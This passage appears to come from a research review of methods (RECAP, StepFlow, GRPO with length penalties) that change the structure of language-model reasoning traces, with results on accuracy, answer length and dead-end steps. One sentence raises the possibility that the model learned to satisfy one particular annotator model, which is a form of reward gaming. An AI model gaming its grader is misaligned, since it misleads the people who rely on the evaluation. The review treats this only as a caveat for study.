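Zhou and colleagues shuffled the credit among the steps of each answer to test whether the graph itself mattered. Qwen2.5-Math-7B's average accuracy over the four sets of questions fell from 81.9% to 79.1%. Average answer length hardly changed, at 340 tokens compared with 352. Giving credit to the right steps therefore seems to improve accuracy, but it isn't needed to shorten the answers.

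RECAP and the method of Li and colleagues both did better when they gave extra credit to selected steps or tokens instead of random ones. Their gains aren't directly comparable because the two studies used different models, training problems and answer lengths. Training the same model with each method would show whether a graph of the text is better than attention for choosing where to give extra credit.

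### Did the structure of the traces change?

Only Xu et al. and Zhou et al. report measuring structure after their changes. Xu et al. recalculated Step-Saliency for AIME 2025 errors with StepFlow switched on. In the early layers, steps depended less on their own words and more on the question. In the late layers, the written answer depended less on its own words.

Part of this result follows from the method, because StepFlow directly moves attention to the question and from the answer to the trace. The recalculation confirms that the change affected the model's predictions, but it doesn't show whether the new traces had longer links, more branches or more subgoals. Determining that would require a graph of the text each model wrote.

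Zhou and colleagues drew such graphs for Qwen2.5-Math-7B and counted the dead ends, which are steps with no path to the final answer. The table gives the range across three annotating models.

| Training | Dead-end steps | Average number of steps |
|---|---|---|
| None | 23.7% to 29.1% | 12.7 |
| GRPO | 19.5% to 25.3% | 9.3 |
| GRPO with a length penalty | 9.6% to 13.6% | 7.5 |
| RECAP | 5.4% to 5.7% | 4.3 |

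This is direct evidence that training can change the structure of what a model writes. Claude Haiku 4.5 also labelled the training graphs, so the model might have learned to satisfy that annotator in particular. However, the other two annotators found nearly the same share of dead ends.

Some of the drop in dead ends may come from how the text is divided into steps. On this mixture of questions, RECAP's answers were only about 4% shorter than those from the length penalty but had 43% fewer steps, so its steps were much longer on average. A long step that contains both a false start and a useful result counts as connected to the answer, so the false start isn't counted as a dead end. Zhou and colleagues also don't report dead ends for the model trained with shuffled credit. That result would show whether the reduction depends on the graph.

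Answers of about four steps also leave little room for any hierarchy. RECAP seems to have produced smaller graphs with fewer unused steps, but not deeper graphs. Qwen2.5-Math-7B isn't a reasoning model, and the long traces of R1-Distill-Qwen-7B may have changed differently.

None of these studies changes attention and then compares the dependency graphs of the resulting traces. The labelled logic problems would make this fairly easy, because each line of the trace names the rule and the earlier fact it uses. A program could read the graph from the text and compare it with the correct proof. If strengthening attention to a distant fact made the model use that fact more often, and strengthening attention to an irrelevant fact did not improve its proofs, that would be good evidence that attention helps produce the structure.
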